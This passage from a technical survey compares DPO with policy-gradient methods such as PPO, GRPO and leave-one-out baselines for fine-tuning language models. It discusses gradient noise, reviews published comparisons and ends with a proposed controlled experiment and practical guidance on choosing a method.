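where τ controls how sharply the margin changes. When τ is large and the reference policy ranks the pair wrongly, the margin is close to β(γ − δ_ref). The reference policy then cancels, and the loss becomes −log σ(β(δ − γ)). With γ near zero, the example's optimum gives A a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.28. The method corrects the ranking by giving up the KL penalty's protection on exactly those pairs.

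With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the gains came from pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly.

### Which failures a baseline could cure

The frozen-checkpoint measurement can test a baseline by recomputing the gradients on the same fresh responses with a leave-one-out baseline. If V falls and ḡ stays the same within its error, the old baseline was adding noise. For pairs of responses in the original two-answer example, which had no baseline, adding a leave-one-out baseline cuts the ratio from 220 to 1. Switching to leave-one-out suits runs where the critic is far off or the reward level is making the gradient norm grow.

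Changing the baseline only partly helps when all rewards in a group are identical. A baseline from outside the group can give an all-correct group a small gradient, but no baseline can create a signal on a prompt that the policy always or never solves. A good baseline also does not prevent jumps in divergence, since Çağatan and Akgün's unstable runs already used a leave-one-out baseline. In training on stored responses, lowering the baseline may delay a collapse, but it does so by adding imitation of the data, not by reducing variance.

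Adding a baseline won't fix any of the DPO failures, because the baseline would cancel out in the loss. The trainer has to stop earlier, choose different pairs or change the loss.

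## Comparing the two approaches fairly

Most people choosing between DPO and policy gradients compare finished models rather than measuring gradient noise. The quality of a finished model also depends on the training data, the reward model, the compute and how carefully the experimenters tuned each method. Head-to-head results are therefore weak evidence about baselines unless the experimenters hold these factors fixed.

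### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues ran their most controlled test on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 runs, they varied how close each method kept the policy to its starting point, using four values of β for DPO and four target KL divergences for PPO. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

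This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a baseline, because the tuned version of PPO already normalised its rewards. The PPO and DPO runs also differed in their settings, not just their random seeds, so they don't measure how much either method's results vary from seed to seed.

On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 points, so the preference is probably real but modest. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO beat the human-written summary in 36% of comparisons and PPO did so in 26%.

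Rafailov and colleagues found no usable PPO model for dialogue. The public one they tried did no better than an untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO.

### Why a better-tuned PPO came out ahead

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite ranking in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They started from a plain PPO with a batch size of 64 and added, in turn, normalised advantages, a larger batch (512 by default), and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. The table gives a reward-model score for dialogue and the percentage of programming problems solved in at least one of 5 attempts (APPS) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContests).

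| Training | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Xu and colleagues say the larger batch helped most, but normalising the advantages produced the largest gain in every column here. The larger batch might have helped more if they had added it first.

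Two of the three changes affect gradient noise. The larger batch averages out more of it, and normalising the advantages subtracts their batch mean, which corrects for a critic whose predictions are all too high or all too low. That error could be large here because a program earned 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Normalising also divides the advantages by their spread, but this can't have helped by rebalancing the policy and critic losses, because the two had separate parameters. Subtracting the mean is therefore a plausible source of the gain, although nobody tested it alone. The third change, a moving reference policy, loosens the KL penalty and lets the policy move further from its starting point.

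The changes to PPO reversed the ranking on code. An iterative form of DPO, which trains on newly generated responses, solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, well above plain PPO but well below the final version of PPO. On dialogue, PPO was ahead even without the changes, scoring 0.706 against 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.611 for ordinary DPO.

The data probably explain more of the gap on dialogue, since fresh responses alone closed about 60% of the distance between DPO and the best PPO. The result was even clearer on a safety dataset, where Xu and colleagues kept the DPO loss unchanged. The share of safe answers rose from 55% to 72% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses from the dataset, and to 99.9% after three rounds of DPO on fresh responses. PPO reached 99.5% and gave more helpful answers.

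DPO failed worst on CodeContests. After training on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved none of the problems, a failure that a baseline couldn't have prevented.

The comparison has weak points. On code, PPO trained for 16 passes and DPO for one, because DPO deteriorated with more. When GPT-4 judged responses to 100 dialogue prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and the rest were ties, so PPO led by only 1.4 standard errors. DPO was also less sensitive to β. Between β = 0.05 and β = 0.2, its dialogue score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611, while PPO's ranged from 0.629 to 0.720. Someone with little time for tuning could reasonably care more about this stability than about PPO's best score.

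### Data against algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the effect of the algorithm with that of the data. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on five preference datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used.

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

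PPO led DPO by an average of 2.3 points on safety, largely because of one dataset of conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four safety datasets, PPO trailed by an average of 0.2 points. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness.

Ivison and colleagues left the reward model's scores unnormalised in PPO and standardised the advantages within each batch. They found PPO quite robust to reward models with different output ranges, as one would expect if the critic and the standardisation remove the effect of the reward level. However, training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the run collapse, and reusing each batch for several passes destabilised it. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, a step that offline DPO does not need.

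### Giving DPO fresh responses

Since PPO trains on fresh responses and ordinary DPO doesn't, a fairer test lets both methods generate. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All methods used the same prompts and the same reward source, an answer checker for mathematics and a reward model for general instructions. Their GRPO trained only on fresh samples, and the advantage they give for it is the reward minus the group mean, which is leave-one-out up to a constant factor. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and GPT-4o's verdicts on two instruction benchmarks:

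| Training | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, all responses generated beforehand | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Moving DPO from stored to fresh responses added 5 points on MATH500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. The differences between online DPO and GRPO were much smaller and did not consistently favour either method. Much of the advantage that earlier studies credited to policy gradients may therefore have come from fresh data.

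The match isn't perfect, because GRPO trained on every response in a group, while DPO trained on one pair. Lanchantin and colleagues tried averaging the DPO loss over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and adding that loss to GRPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference on mathematics.

Although DPO's loss needs no baseline, they also report frequent instability in training, with runs that suddenly diverged. Raising Adam's small constant ε reduced the problem. Their explanation is that when gradients are close to zero, a tiny ε lets Adam take nearly full-sized steps in directions that are mostly noise.

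In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO for both offline and online training on Reddit summaries, so that the optimiser would not confound the comparison. They prove that the two should reach the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and the optimisation is exact. They explain why online training still tends to do better without appealing to variance, arguing that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more from limited preference pairs than a policy does.

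Other evidence points to the explicit reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), a separately trained preference model classified newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, warn against reading too much into their method's win over DPO, because only their method had a reward model. They recommend comparing it with PPO using the same reward model, prompts and generation budget.

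### Larger studies and matched groups

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods over about 240 runs in one codebase. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58.0% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems when trained with a GRPO variant and 49.1% when trained with DPO, with three seeds per method. But the GRPO variant sampled fresh responses and had no KL penalty, while DPO used stored pairs and a β of 0.1, so the 9-point gap can't be attributed to the gradient estimator.

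Changing only the preference loss had little effect. Li compared DPO with 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and found none significantly better after correcting for multiple comparisons. Policy-gradient losses differed more. Two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2%, though those figures come from checkpoints after the first epoch. The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Five methods that were spread over 19 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of one another on the harder MATH benchmark.

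The freshness of the training data can also confound a comparison between two policy-gradient methods. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search the web, with three runs per setting, and found that leave-one-out learned from fewer samples than GRPO. They attribute this to leave-one-out's use of on-policy data, not to the removal of GRPO's normalisation.

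*Humanline* (2025) matches the two methods more closely. Its online GRPO samples about once every 32 steps, as its online DPO does, and uses groups of two so that both methods train on about the same amount of data. With groups of two, however, GRPO's division by the group's spread turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The policy gradient therefore loses the size of the reward gap, which is what distinguishes it from DPO with hard labels.

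### How many runs it takes to judge stability

Showing that one method is more stable than another requires measuring how much results vary between training runs, which few of these studies did. Lanchantin and colleagues calculated their standard errors for mathematics from 50 sampled solutions per problem, not from repeated training.

Repeated runs of the same method can give very different results. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with four seeds. Two runs of plain GRPO reached 43–47% accuracy and the other two collapsed to 7.7%. If half of all runs collapse, a study with three seeds has a one-in-eight chance of including no collapsed run.

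DPO can be very consistent across seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to describe its own internal activations, and DPO raised one quality score by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. But that task differs from the puzzles, so the two results can't be used to rank the methods. Li's study tested both methods on the same task, and the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.57 points for the GRPO variant and 0.61 for DPO. In a separate set of runs with five seeds, DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, which also shows how poorly three seeds estimate a spread.

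An apparent lack of spread between runs can come from a software bug. Li discovered that the random seed wasn't reaching PyTorch's data sampler, so supposedly independent runs had been identical.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) is a good model for designing such studies, although it doesn't test DPO. It compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, using the same prompts, the same answer checker and three seeds per method. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and success criterion before training. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on a counting task. Regenerating the answers over three rounds closed about 30% of the largest gap, so stale data explained only part of that gap.

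### An experiment that isolates variance

None of these studies varies the noise while keeping the expected update fixed. A single experiment could do this for both families. For each prompt, the current policy generates two responses, and one reward model rates them. All versions share the prompts, β, starting policy and batch size, and differ only in how they turn the two rewards into weights on the scores s₁ and s₂.

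Let R be the KL-regularised return, Δr the reward gap and Δr̂ the implicit reward gap. Let z be a random label that equals 1 with probability σ(Δr) and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the ratio of variance to squared signal for one pair at the start of the two-answer example:

| Version | Update from one pair | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no baseline | ½(R₁s₁ + R₂s₂) | 220 |
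| Policy gradient, leave-one-out | ½(Δr − Δr̂)(s₁ − s₂) | 1 |
| DPO, hard labels | β(z − σ(Δr̂))(s₁ − s₂) | 8.4 |
| DPO, soft labels | β(σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂))(s₁ − s₂) | 1 |

The two policy gradients have the same expected update at any given policy, so a difference in how they train measures the effect of omitting the baseline. Hard and soft labels also give the same expected update, so a difference between them measures the effect of label noise. Leave-one-out and soft-label DPO are equally noisy at the start of the example but weight pairs differently. If they train differently, the shape of the weight is a likelier reason than noise.

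For the result to be meaningful, each version would need its own learning rate, chosen from an equally large sweep, because the updates differ in size. A shared rate would hide the main benefit of lower noise, which is that it allows larger steps. The comparison would also have to account for the policies diverging after the first update, since each version then trains on its own samples. Training on stored pairs would keep the data identical, but the version without a baseline would have to be dropped, because the reward level biases its update on old data.

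The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between seeds. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, a study needs about 9 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and about 80 per version to detect a 1-point difference. Trainers should also count collapsed runs separately, because averaging them with good runs gives a score that is typical of neither group.

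### Choosing a method

Researchers seldom give gradient noise as their reason for choosing one method over the other. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity to its simple offline training, and GRPO's to its success with reasoning models. Ivison and colleagues recommend PPO with a large reward model because it scored best, but note that it uses much more compute than DPO.

The table gives a starting point for common situations:

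| Data and reward signal | Compute for generation | Method | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs that resemble the model's own responses | None | Offline DPO | Margins on held-out pairs |
| Ranked pairs from a different source | None | Fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then DPO | Samples from the trained model |
| Ranked pairs and a reward model | Periodic | DPO on regenerated pairs | Sudden divergence, response length |
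| A reward model with trustworthy score gaps | Every step | Leave-one-out, two to four responses per prompt | Reward scale, KL divergence |
| Answers that a program can check | Every step | Group mean, about eight responses per prompt | Groups with identical rewards |
| Stored responses with scores | None | Regression on reward differences | Distance between policy and data |

If a trainer has a reward model and enough compute to sample fresh responses, the choice between online DPO and leave-one-out depends on how much they trust the size of the gaps between reward scores. Leave-one-out uses the size of the gaps, so it learns more from each pair when the gaps are accurate. DPO with hard labels uses only which response scored higher, which is safer if the reward model ranks responses well but the scale of its scores is unreliable.

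For tasks with checkable answers, Verma advises starting with plain GRPO and changing it only in response to a specific failure. He expects leave-one-out to be slightly cleaner than GRPO but not fundamentally different.

How often to regenerate pairs for DPO depends on the task. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, updating the generator every 100 steps was enough for mathematics, but training on general instructions was too unstable at that interval, so they updated it every 5 or 10 steps. Longer intervals allow generation to run in parallel with training, so it makes sense to start with a short interval and lengthen it while held-out reward and response length stay steady.
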